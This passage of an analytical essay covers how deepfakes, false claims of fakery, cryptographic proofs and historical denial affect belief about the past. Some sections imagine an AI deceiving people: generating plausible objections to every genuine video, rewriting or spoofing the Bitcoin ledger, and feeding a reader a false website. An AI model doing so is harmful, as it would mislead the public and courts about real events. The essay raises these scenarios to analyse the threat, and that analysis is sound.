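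Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can benefit in this way. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had made an arguably offensive remark. All five experiments used written accounts, but in two of them some participants saw a video instead.

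In four of the experiments, each participant then saw either no response from the politician or one of two invented responses claiming that the story was false. One response appealed to uncertainty about what is real. It was modelled partly on the remark by Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, about an Amnesty International report that "You can forge anything these days". The other blamed the politician's opponents, as an American mayor had when recordings of him making derogatory comments came out. Both responses give people a reason to raise *f*, because the first suggests that faking is easy and the second suggests a motive for it.

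Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows the change in their combined support, compared with when the politician gave no response, for the two experiments that used both text and video. The change is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary, and researchers in the field consider 0.2 a medium effect.

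| Form of the story | Appeal to uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no significant effect | +0.14 |

Falsely calling a written story fake helped the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became more favourable to the politician on average.

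For a false history, what people believe about the event matters more than whether they support the politician, and the results on belief are mixed. The first, second and fourth experiments found no significant effect, but their questions were ambiguous. In the fifth, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response from the politician, 44% believed so, compared with 36% of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who saw the politician blame opponents. One short statement from someone with an obvious reason to lie therefore reduced belief in a true report by eight or nine percentage points. Schiff and colleagues urge caution because the result depends on how they worded the question.

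It isn't clear how much of this benefit comes from the existence of fakes. The third experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty won more support than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was too small to rule out chance. Politicians may benefit from denial itself, as they did long before deepfakes. A single claim of fakery didn't reduce trust in the media compared with no response, although the experiments didn't test the effect of repeated claims. The same researchers found in another experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

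The video results were mostly reassuring, since the denials failed in three of the four comparisons. The fourth could be an early sign of change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the November 2022 experiment. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong, and its participants were recruited through a different platform, so Schiff and colleagues couldn't tell what had caused the difference. The wording of the denials may also explain part of the gap between text and video, because the politician only had to deny the written story but had to claim that somebody had faked the video. Tools for generating realistic images and video have since become widely available, and viewers may now find video easier to dismiss.

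### Genuine footage dismissed as AI

People have also rejected genuine recordings outside the laboratory. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some of his opponents claimed the video was computer-generated. According to Rini, it was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

A more recent case began in January 2026, when federal agents killed a man named Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Days later, a video appeared of an earlier encounter between Pretti and Department of Homeland Security officers. The video was real, but Poynter (2026) reports in a commentary that many online commenters insisted it was AI-generated. Poynter doesn't say how many of them believed this, or whether they changed their minds when journalists responded.

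The commenters had some reason to be suspicious. In the same month, the White House had posted a picture of a protester arrested in Minneapolis, altered to add tears and darken her skin. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs, journalists hesitated over whether it was real, partly because his earlier posts had included altered images. Detection software was little help, and deepfakes of Maduro were also circulating. A well-known source had made its genuine pictures less convincing by posting altered ones.

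Well-meaning people can cause the same damage. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, a sheriff's office in Utah shared what it called a much clearer image of the suspect, and later admitted that AI seemed to have altered it. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the original security footage could then point to a misleading version of it.

These cases show that people now use AI as a reason to reject real evidence. They don't show how common this is, because a journalist is more likely to write about a video that people doubted than about the many they accepted. The Pretti case also falls well short of epistemic collapse. Most of the public may have accepted the video even if a great many commenters doubted it, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone organised the denials.

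### Doubts that are cheap to raise and expensive to answer

Denying that a piece of evidence is genuine takes a few seconds, but answering the denial can take months. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that a digital item might be the work of AI. To answer one, the other side may need the original file, the device that recorded it, records from the platform that carried it, laboratory analysis and an expert witness. Even if the judges reject the objection, it may have delayed the trial and used up the other side's money.

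Preserving a file carefully doesn't remove doubt about it, because hashes and custody records can't show that it was genuine when someone first uploaded it. Signed records of how a camera made a picture don't prove that the scene was what it appeared to be, and most witnesses in war zones use ordinary phones that don't produce such records.

If the court demanded a full forensic examination whenever someone said "deepfake", it would exclude much genuine evidence. If it ignored every objection until someone proved the item false, a defendant without money for experts could not challenge a real fake. Dashti proposes a test with three stages:

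1. The party offering the item explains where it came from, how someone collected and preserved it, and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. A picture used as background needs less support than the only recording of an order to kill.
2. The objector gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular item. Examples are a missing original, conflicting versions, unexplained editing, or a credible detector alert about one face or one stretch of sound. It is not enough to say that videos can be faked.
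3. The judges examine the item in proportion to its importance and to the strength of the doubt. They can order the release of records, hear an expert, ask for corroboration, give the item less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

Only a reason specific to the item should trigger the extra examination. A sensible judge's estimate of *f* in the calculation above already allows for the general possibility of deepfakes. She has no reason to raise that estimate when someone mentions the possibility again, but she might have one if she learns that the original file has disappeared.

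The second stage could conflict with the court's founding treaty, which forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti argues that the test respects this rule because the accused has to give a reason for doubt but doesn't have to prove that the item is fake. If the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider giving the defence access to it before they dismiss an objection as too vague.

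The court hasn't yet decided an objection of this kind, but an earlier case shows how the test might work. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, in a case involving social-media videos of alleged executions. Under the test, prosecutors would have had to trace the videos' upload history and establish where and when they were filmed. Al-Werfalli could not have objected merely that execution videos can be faked. But the court would not have counted it against the prosecutors that footage from 2017 lacked a signed record from the camera.

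The test has limits even in court. For example, it can't detect that a real recording shows a staged event, and it doesn't give every defendant equal access to experts. It is even harder to apply outside court, where no judge can make a person commenting on a video give a reason, or make the police release the original file.

A capable AI might also get past the second stage. The test filters out lazy objections, but an AI could write a specific and plausible objection to every genuine video of an event, pointing to a shadow in one and a compression error in another. Each objection would take almost no effort to write, and an investigator might need days to answer it. AI could also speed up some of the answers, for instance by comparing hundreds of videos of the same street. It would help less when the answer depended on examining the original phone or finding the person who held it.

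## Why a valid cryptographic proof may fail to convince

A cryptographic timestamp should be easier to defend than a video because anyone who doubts it can repeat the check and should get the same answer. But few people will run the check, and those who do must trust much more than the mathematics.

### One check and what it depends on

Suppose a letter from 2024 shows a minister ordering a police raid, and a schoolteacher reads that the letter is a recent fake. A friend sends her the letter with a small proof file that links it to an entry from March 2024 in Bitcoin's public ledger. She installs a program, gives it both files and sees a green tick. The program has made the same check as the sceptic did, using the ledger instead of the old newspaper.

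| What she relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hash function | Someone finds a way to make a different letter with the same hash |
| The program | It shows a tick whatever files she gives it |
| Her computer | Malicious code changes what the program reads or what the screen shows |
| The ledger | Someone has rewritten it, or the website she reads it through shows a false copy |
| The keys, if the minister signed the letter | Someone stole the secret key, or the public key she has belongs to somebody else |
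| The explanation of the result | She thinks the tick means that the letter is true, or someone persuades her that it means nothing |

Mathematics covers only part of this. Cryptographers can prove that a match with the ledger means the letter hasn't changed since March 2024, but only if they assume that nobody can find two files with the same hash, which they can't prove. People trust SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin uses, because attempts to break it have failed since its publication in 2001. She also has to trust the program, the computer and the keys, and so depends on the competence and honesty of people she will never meet.

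The least reliable part of the check limits how much the tick can raise her odds that the letter is genuine. *f* is the chance that she would see the tick even if the letter were a later forgery. Someone guessing at random would match a particular SHA-256 hash about once in 10<sup>77</sup> attempts. But if she thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that a forger controls the program or the website, *f* is at least 1 in 200, and the tick can multiply her odds by at most 200. Running a different program on a different computer might change that limit, but a stronger hash function wouldn't.

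Most people would do neither. They would read that an expert had checked the letter, or they would ask an AI system. For them, everything in the table depends on whether they believe the expert, so anyone who wants them to reject the letter can attack the expert's reputation and ignore the rest. If they ask the same AI that is promoting the false account, even a perfect timestamp won't protect them.

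### Failures a doubter can point to

Parts of this chain have failed before. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Amsterdam research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a longtime standard. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) calls this the last big break of a cryptographic hash and describes SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as "untouched in practice".

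The researchers made both PDF files themselves, which is far easier than creating a file with the same hash as an existing one. A forger could use their method to prepare two contracts with the same hash, timestamp the honest one and present the fraudulent one years later. He couldn't use it to replace an ordinary letter that someone else wrote and timestamped. Old SHA-1 timestamps on such letters are therefore still good evidence, but someone who has heard only that SHA-1 is broken will probably assume the opposite.

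In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. The intruder issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers that checked the false Google certificate found a mathematically valid signature, because DigiNotar's own systems had produced it. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

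Quantum computers could undermine old signatures on a much larger scale, although nobody has yet built one large enough. Most signatures in use depend on RSA or on elliptic curves. RSA is secure because nobody knows a practical way, with an ordinary computer, to find the two large prime numbers whose product is in the public key. A large quantum computer could find them quickly and work out the secret key. The computer's owner could then write a letter in the name of a minister who retired in 2015, date it 2015 and sign it with the minister's key.

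A signature forged with a quantum computer would pass the same test as a genuine one. Genuine signatures from 2015 would therefore lose most of their value as evidence, unless something else showed that they existed before anyone had a computer that could forge them. A timestamp can show this if it depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers expect quantum computers to weaken far less than those signatures.

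### SHA-256 and the move to new cryptography in late 2026

By December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of SHA-256. The cryptographer Adam Back, whose Hashcash system was a forerunner of Bitcoin mining, said that SHA-256 was unlikely to be affected even if mathematicians settled an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* reports his remark and also quotes Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin developer, who suggested keeping hash-based systems ready in case others failed. Both men have an interest in Bitcoin's reputation, but a developer who expected hash functions to fail soon would be unlikely to choose them as a fallback.

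Someone searching the web can still find a claim that SHA-256 has been broken. *First verified SHA-256 second-preimage collision*, an automated "AI Analysis" on the security website OffSeq, describes a new message with the same hash as the first entry in Bitcoin's ledger. A method that did this for any file would make the schoolteacher's timestamp useless as evidence. If the claim were true, anyone could confirm it by hashing the two messages and comparing the results, yet cryptographers still use SHA-256. A reader who doesn't know how to make that comparison can only rely on the word "verified" in the title.

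Replacing RSA and elliptic curves with "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers, is far from finished. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* that most human traffic reaching it had post-quantum encryption. By December 2026 the share was 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. These figures measure protection against eavesdropping, but don't show how many signatures a quantum computer could still forge.

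Replacing the signatures inside devices may take longer. A computer or phone uses them to check that its basic software came from the manufacturer. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that the algorithms behind these checks "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports. The schoolteacher could therefore run a sound hash function on a computer that accepts forged software.

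Reports disagree about the official US deadlines. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, an executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption* says that an October roadmap from NIST, the US standards agency, still gives 2035 as the main target, with earlier dates for some high-priority systems. Britain wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

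### Whether an AI could rewrite the ledger

The forum thread about timestamping left open whether an AI could rewrite the ledger. One commenter suggested it could, through a "51% attack" or even a 99.999% one. In a 51% attack, someone who controls most of the computing power used for mining builds a rival version of the ledger. Bitcoin's software follows the valid version with the most work behind it, so the rival version eventually wins. Someone replied that a false history would need just as much work behind it.

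A rough calculation supports the reply, at least for attackers with limited hardware. Suppose that redoing all the work since March 2024 would take today's entire mining network two years. An AI that seized a share *s* of the existing machines would have to redo those two years of work and also outpace the honest miners, who would continue with the remaining 1 − *s*. It would overtake them after *t* years, where

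*s* × *t* = 2 + (1 − *s*) × *t*, so *t* = 2 ÷ (2*s* − 1)

An AI with 51% of the machines would take 100 years to redo two years of work and overtake the honest ledger, so a bare majority is dangerous mainly to very recent entries. With 99.999%, it would still take just over two years, because the same machines can't redo the work any faster. Everyone would also notice, because the honest ledger would almost stop growing as soon as the AI diverted the machines.

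The reply is much weaker if the AI can build new machines. With 100 times the computing power of the existing network, it would need only about a week to produce its own version of the ledger. It could do this in secret and then release the result. People with old copies of the ledger could show that two versions existed, but the software's rule would favour the AI's version. Everyone else would have to decide whether to believe the people with the old copies.

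If the AI could physically overwrite every copy of the ledger, as the commenter also suggested, it might not need to match the original work. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining to the computing power available, so a ledger built with very little work can still be consistent with itself. People could detect the forgery by comparing it with a version that contains more work, or by remembering how much work there should be. If no such version or memory survived, the AI would have little need to match the original work.

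An AI that only wanted to deceive the schoolteacher would need none of this. It could give her a false website for reading the ledger, or tell her that someone had rewritten the ledger years ago. Flaws in the ledger's software could make such a story more believable. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that in October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the most widely used program for running the network, and that developers fixed it before the details came out. A crash bug doesn't let anyone alter old entries, but few people outside the field would know that.

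### Why people could believe that an AI had broken it

By late 2026, AI systems had done enough in mathematics and computer security to make it seem possible that someone had secretly broken encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced AI-assisted proofs of several famous conjectures, though nobody had verified them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Anthropic also said that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those flaws were coding mistakes, which programmers can fix without changing the underlying mathematics.

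AI systems have also made progress against the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports results against several algorithms. The most important result concerns HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours. The other main result concerns AES, a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds because the full cipher is too hard to attack. The table includes these results and two later ones.

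| Target | What researchers achieved with AI | Why systems in use were safe |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Reduced the cost of breaking its smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps | Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process |
| AES-128, 7 of its 10 rounds | Attacked it 200 to 800 times faster than before | The attack leaves out three rounds and still needs 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing |
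| LEA, a cipher for small devices, 13 of its 24 rounds | Recovered a key in under an hour on a desktop computer | The attack doesn't work on all 24 rounds |
| SHA-1 | Improved existing attacks by less than ten times | SHA-1 was already obsolete |
| An 896-bit RSA challenge | Broke it in about ten days with thousands of chips | They found no faster method, and the 2048-bit keys in common use are far harder to break |
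| The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Found a faster quantum method for some of the problems | It is faster only at sizes far beyond those in use |

None of these results would let someone alter a letter with a SHA-256 timestamp. But experts can't always tell quickly whether a new attack works. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so anyone can test it. The AES attack is far too slow to run. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that AI models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. He also thinks that ciphers like AES are less exposed than public-key methods such as RSA, because their messy design gives an attacker little mathematical structure to exploit.

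A false rumour in November 2026 showed how quickly people could come to believe that a cryptographic system had been broken. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would all but break RSA. He said he didn't know how much to believe them, and later struck the comment out. Four days later an app developer posted that an AI laboratory had reportedly cracked RSA-2048, and Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people".

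People searching for clues noticed that twenty-one cryptographers had just formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group and that an Anthropic engineer had linked to its website. An organiser of an MIT workshop then added to the speculation by renaming a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claims. Some people discussed emergency changes to their systems, and others suggested stockpiling food and water, according to IT Masters Mag's *Anthropic y criptografía poscuántica*.

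Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November, none of which concerned RSA. The one that had alarmed people described the quantum method in the last row of the table. The review group estimated that using this method against today's encryption would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

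Almost everyone had to take the experts' word for this. Three researchers who had reviewed the work told NPR that the attack was completely impractical, but they asked not to be named (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, said he had a copy of the main paper and posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove it. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), someone else posted a title with the same hash less than an hour later. If that report is right, the hash proved that Kobeissi knew the title, but not that he had understood the paper or was right to tell people that Bitcoin was safe.

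Official statements left room for suspicion. On 2 December the NSA called recent discoveries by AI companies a significant threat and urged faster upgrades. The same day it joined two other agencies in saying that AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The statements are compatible because the first is about preparing for the future. Even so, one investor suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to break RSA.

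A rumour like this is hard to disprove. A laboratory that had broken RSA would have good reason to keep quiet until banks and governments had replaced it, so the public can infer little from silence. Even sensible precautions can look suspicious. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

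Someone faced with an unwelcome timestamp could therefore claim that an AI had secretly broken SHA-256. A listener who remembered the scare of November 2026 might find this plausible and raise her estimate of *f*, as the reader of the unicorn archive did when someone told her that the hash functions had failed. But the scare is only indirect evidence that this would work. It was about bank accounts and private messages, it subsided within days, and it didn't test whether anyone would give up a belief about the past.

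### Leaked emails and the signatures on them

Leaked emails offer a more direct test, because in some disputes people used cryptography to establish what somebody had written. Many mail servers sign the text and most of the headers of outgoing messages under a system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which helps stop spammers from faking a sender's address. The recipient's server looks up the matching public key and checks the signature, normally within minutes. The signature then stays in the mailbox for years.

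In 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Readers had good reason to wonder whether somebody had altered them, so WikiLeaks displayed the result of the DKIM check with each email. Clinton's campaign declined to confirm that the emails were genuine and stressed that Russia had stolen them.

One message suggested that Donna Brazile had given the campaign advance notice of a question for a televised event. When a television interviewer asked her about it in October, Brazile, by then the interim head of the Democratic Party, said that she had seen many doctored emails. The security researcher Robert Graham checked the message's signature and found it valid. The following March, Brazile wrote that sending such emails had been a mistake. The check gave outsiders good evidence that the message had not been doctored,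 months before she acknowledged the emails. It is unclear how many voters heard about the check or changed their minds because of it.

A valid signature showed that someone with the mail server's secret key had signed exactly that text. It didn't show who had typed it, because a server administrator or an intruder in the account could have sent a message in the owner's name. It also didn't show whether WikiLeaks had published a fair selection. An email without a valid signature wasn't necessarily fake, since some servers didn't sign their mail and others altered messages in transit. A critic of the leak could accept every valid signature and still dispute what the emails meant.

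The proof also depended on how well the mail provider looked after its keys. In 2012 the security researcher Zachary Harris pointed out that Google's DKIM keys were short enough to crack within hours on rented computers, and he forged emails from the company's founders to prove it. Google switched to longer keys, then used a single one until 2016. Because people had archived the public half of that key, Graham could still use it in 2020 to verify an email from 2015 that was said to come from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden.

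Green thinks that ordinary email should not provide such lasting proof. DKIM only has to work for the few hours a message might spend in transit, and nobody asked customers whether they wanted a permanent signature on everything they wrote. With Michael Specter and Sunoo Park, he argues that these signatures help thieves and blackmailers, who can prove to a buyer or a newspaper that stolen messages are authentic. Their paper *KeyForge* proposes a cryptographic remedy. Green has also suggested a simpler one, that Google regularly change its DKIM keys and publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so someone whose email was stolen could plausibly deny having written it.

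Some people already do this for their own domains. In *DKIM*, the programmer diziet (2023) released a tool that automatically replaces the keys and publishes the old ones. The owner of another domain writes in *dkim privates* that they have published old keys for more than three years.

One objection to publishing old DKIM keys is that the public sometimes benefits from being able to authenticate a politician's leaked emails. Green replies that the same proof helps criminals who steal from innocent people, and that anyone who wants to sign a message permanently can use other software. Critics also worry that many people would go on trusting DKIM signatures after the keys were public, which would make forgeries more convincing. But Green notes that someone may already have stolen old keys that Google still keeps secret. That person could forge emails that everyone would accept as genuine.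 Publishing the keys would at least warn people not to trust the signatures.

Publishing the keys would weaken evidence about the past in much the same way as a quantum computer that could forge old signatures. If a signed email surfaced after the key's release, the signature's likelihood ratio would fall to about 1, so it would barely help show whether the email was real. This would not affect emails that someone had already timestamped with their signatures, because the timestamp would show that the signature was made while the key was still secret. But few people timestamp their mail, and most people who might later want to deny a message have no reason to start.

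## Cases in which people rejected physical evidence

The signatures on leaked emails are a limited test, because few people understand them. But large groups have also rejected tree rings, mass graves and paper ballots, all without AI. These cases show how doubters attacked the evidence, roughly how many people they convinced and how long the denial lasted.

### Fomenko's New Chronology

Anatoly Fomenko, a well-known topologist at Moscow State University, has argued since the 1970s that most of the events historians assign to ancient Egypt, Greece and Rome happened in the Middle Ages, more than a thousand years later. According to this "New Chronology", an empire called Great Tartaria dominated the world before 1600, and the Vatican and others falsified the records to hide it.

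Physical dating methods contradict this, so Fomenko attacks them. He argues that counting rings gives only relative dates for wood older than the oldest living trees, so specialists have to use conventional history to anchor those dates. He also claims that the tree-ring record has a break around the year 1000. He cites objects of known age that laboratories misdated using radiocarbon. He complains that before measuring a sample, laboratories ask archaeologists how old it should be, and that radiocarbon calibration is based on too few samples.

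Fomenko's argument is more persuasive because some of it is true. Laboratories do make mistakes, and they often ask for an expected age. But the carbon-14 jump of 774 falls in the same year in tree-ring records from five continents. For Fomenko to be right, all of those records and the polar ice would need to have the same break.

Fomenko claims that the Novgorod of the medieval chronicles was really Yaroslavl, a different Russian city. But under one street in Novgorod, archaeologists found 28 layers of log paving on top of each other, with tree-ring dates from 953 to 1462. Fomenko also used the slow movement of the stars to date the star catalogue in Ptolemy's *Almagest* to the Middle Ages. Astronomers who repeated the calculation with more stars got a date close to the traditional one.

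His books have sold more than a million copies in Russia, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted the theory in the 1990s. Sales don't show how many readers believed it, since people also buy such books for entertainment. Historians and scientists overwhelmingly reject it, but some Chinese writers have borrowed from it to claim that Europeans invented much of ancient Greek and Roman history. He Xin, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a book on the subject in 2013.

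Fomenko attracted a large readership without handling any physical samples, but after half a century his theory is still a fringe belief. No government backed him, and anyone who doubted him could consult a historian.

### The Katyn massacre

The Soviet government had far more power over what people could read. In April and May 1940 its secret police, the NKVD, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, most of them officers, policemen and officials. They shot 4,421 of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Gregory's *Scurrilous Provocation* uses Communist Party files to describe the cover-up that followed.

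German troops found the graves after occupying the area, and Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, publicised them in April 1943 to divide the Allies. The Germans invited the Polish Red Cross to take part in the exhumations. Strong evidence dated the killings to the spring of 1940. The prisoners' families had stopped receiving letters then, and the latest papers on the bodies dated from about the same time. A forester judged that the young pines had stood on the graves for about three years. The Germans didn't reach Smolensk until July 1941, so they could not have killed men who died in 1940. However, the killers had used German ammunition, which seemed to implicate the Germans, and Goebbels worried about this in his diary.

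The Soviet army retook Smolensk in September 1943, and security officers began preparing evidence for a new inquiry. The surgeon Nikolai Burdenko led the Soviet Special Commission (1944), whose members were all Soviet and included a novelist and a senior churchman. Its report claimed that the graves held 11,000 bodies. According to the report, the Poles had been repairing roads near Smolensk in 1941, no trains were available to evacuate them, and the Germans captured and shot them that autumn.

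The testimony in the report was full of everyday detail. Three women who had worked at a country house used by German staff described lorries stopping in the forest and single shots at regular intervals. One of them remembered a bloodstain on the cuff of a tall, red-haired German who came into the kitchen for water. Twelve named witnesses, including a doctor and two priests, supported the claim that Polish prisoners were still working on the roads after the Germans arrived.

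A schoolteacher gave testimony designed to discredit the German evidence. She said that she had hidden an escaped Pole in her attic during the occupation, and produced a book in which she had noted his name. His name was also on the German list of men shot in the spring of 1940. If she was telling the truth, the list was wrong. But whoever prepared her testimony could have taken the name from the list. The commission also produced papers, supposedly from the bodies, dated as late as June 1941.

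Someone in London in 1944 could reasonably have believed the wrong side. Goebbels had a strong motive to blame the Soviets whether or not they were guilty, so his announcement alone was weak evidence. The rival account came from a respected scientist in an allied country, but nobody independent could check it.

At Nuremberg, Soviet prosecutors submitted the report as evidence against the Nazi leaders, but the judges left Katyn out of their verdict. A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the NKVD in 1952. Outside the Soviet bloc, the false account therefore had little official support within a decade. Inside the bloc it remained official for more than forty years, and Soviet leaders had to keep working to defend it:

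- In 1959 the security chief Alexander Shelepin told Nikita Khrushchev that 21,857 people had died, and proposed destroying most of the files. Khrushchev didn't adopt the proposal.
- In the early 1970s the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling body, tried to get the British government to intervene over a BBC film about Katyn. It instructed its ambassador to claim that the Nuremberg judges had found Germans guilty of the massacre, which they had not.
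- In 1976 Andropov, Kuznetsov and Katushev, in a *Note* to the party's Central Committee, proposed that Poland and the Soviet Union coordinate their response to Western accounts. The Politburo then told the KGB to warn Western governments through unofficial channels.

It is hard to know how many people believed the official account, because nobody could run an honest poll. In Poland, it seems to have silenced more people than it convinced. Gregory describes the subject as never far below the surface there, and thousands of families had their own reasons to doubt the official account. Soviet citizens without such family connections had less reason to question it.

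The Soviet Union gave up the official account when defending it became too harmful politically. In the late 1980s a joint commission of Soviet and Polish scholars made no progress, because the Soviet members weren't allowed to question the official version. The Poles published the 1943 Red Cross report anyway. In March 1989 three senior Soviet officials advised that telling the truth might do less damage than further delay. The following month Sukharev, Kryuchkov and colleagues (1989) proposed an official investigation by the KGB and others. Historians who had not seen the execution order still found enough evidence in the archives, including transport records and lists of "departing" prisoners, to prove Soviet guilt.

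Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted in April 1990 that the NKVD had carried out the Katyn massacre. In January 1991 it told the Polish ambassador that Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, had been responsible, an account that still protected Stalin. Boris Yeltsin's government released the execution order that Stalin had signed in October 1992.

The Soviet Union's confession to the Katyń massacre did not end the dispute over it. Guryavov reports in *Victims of the Katyń Massacre refused rehabilitation* that Russia's military prosecutors refused in 2006 to recognise the dead as victims of political repression. Some Russian writers still blame the Germans and call the Soviet execution order a forgery.

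Katyn suggests that an AI's false account of the past could eventually be exposed if the AI left the archives alone. The Polish evidence existed throughout, and the Soviet state kept the documents that finally proved its guilt. But the false account lasted for decades, which would be long enough for many purposes.

### Irving v Penguin and Lipstadt

Holocaust deniers have tried to use physical evidence to dispute the historical record. In 1988 Ernst Zündel, on trial in Canada over denial literature, commissioned a report from Fred Leuchter, an American who worked on execution equipment. Leuchter went to Auschwitz, broke pieces of brick from the ruins without permission and sent them to a laboratory. He argued that the gas chambers could not have been used for killing because their walls lacked Prussian blue, a pigment that cyanide can leave behind. He was wrong, because cyanide does not always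 produce the pigment, and later tests by the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków found cyanide residue in the gas chamber ruins.

The court ruled that he wasn't qualified to give expert evidence on this. His method was also flawed. Cyanide penetrates only a very thin layer of brick, but the laboratory, which didn't know what the samples were for, ground up much thicker pieces and so diluted any traces. Killing lice also takes far more cyanide and much longer exposure than killing people, so the rooms used for delousing clothes were more likely to turn blue. Polish forensic scientists later tested for cyanide compounds other than the blue one, and found traces in the ruins of the gas chambers and none in the prisoners' living quarters.

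Leuchter's report still circulated widely because it looked like hard evidence. It had samples and laboratory results, and a reader couldn't easily see what was wrong with them. David Irving, a British author of books on the Second World War, endorsed the report. When the American historian Deborah Lipstadt described him as a Holocaust denier, he sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel in London.

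In David Irving's libel suit, English law required the defendants to prove that what Deborah Lipstadt had written about him was substantially true. The historian Richard Evans and his assistants checked Irving's claims against the original documents to see whether he had used them honestly. Robert Jan van Pelt, an architectural historian, assembled the evidence about Auschwitz. Irving concentrated on the collapsed roof of one gas chamber, arguing that it had no holes through which guards could have dropped the poison. The roof was in too poor a state to settle the question, but van Pelt's case didn't depend on it. Building plans, wartime letters and separate accounts by survivors and perpetrators all supported the conclusion that people had been gassed there.

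On 11 April 2000 Mr Justice Gray ruled for the defendants. He found that there had been gas chambers at Auschwitz in which hundreds of thousands of Jews died, and that Irving had persistently and deliberately misrepresented evidence for ideological reasons. Irving had conceded during the trial that hundreds of thousands of Jews had died in the gas chambers of other camps. He was refused permission to appeal.

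The trial tested the evidence well because Irving had to produce his documents and answer questions about them, whereas online he could have changed the subject. But it took months of hearings and cost the defence an estimated £2 million, which few people could spend on answering one denier.

Holocaust denial remains rare in the United States, although some polls suggest otherwise. In a December 2023 online poll of people who had volunteered to take surveys, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked the same question in January 2024, using a panel it had recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. People who join online panels for small rewards sometimes click through the questions without reading them, which can make a rare belief look common.

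### The hand count in Georgia

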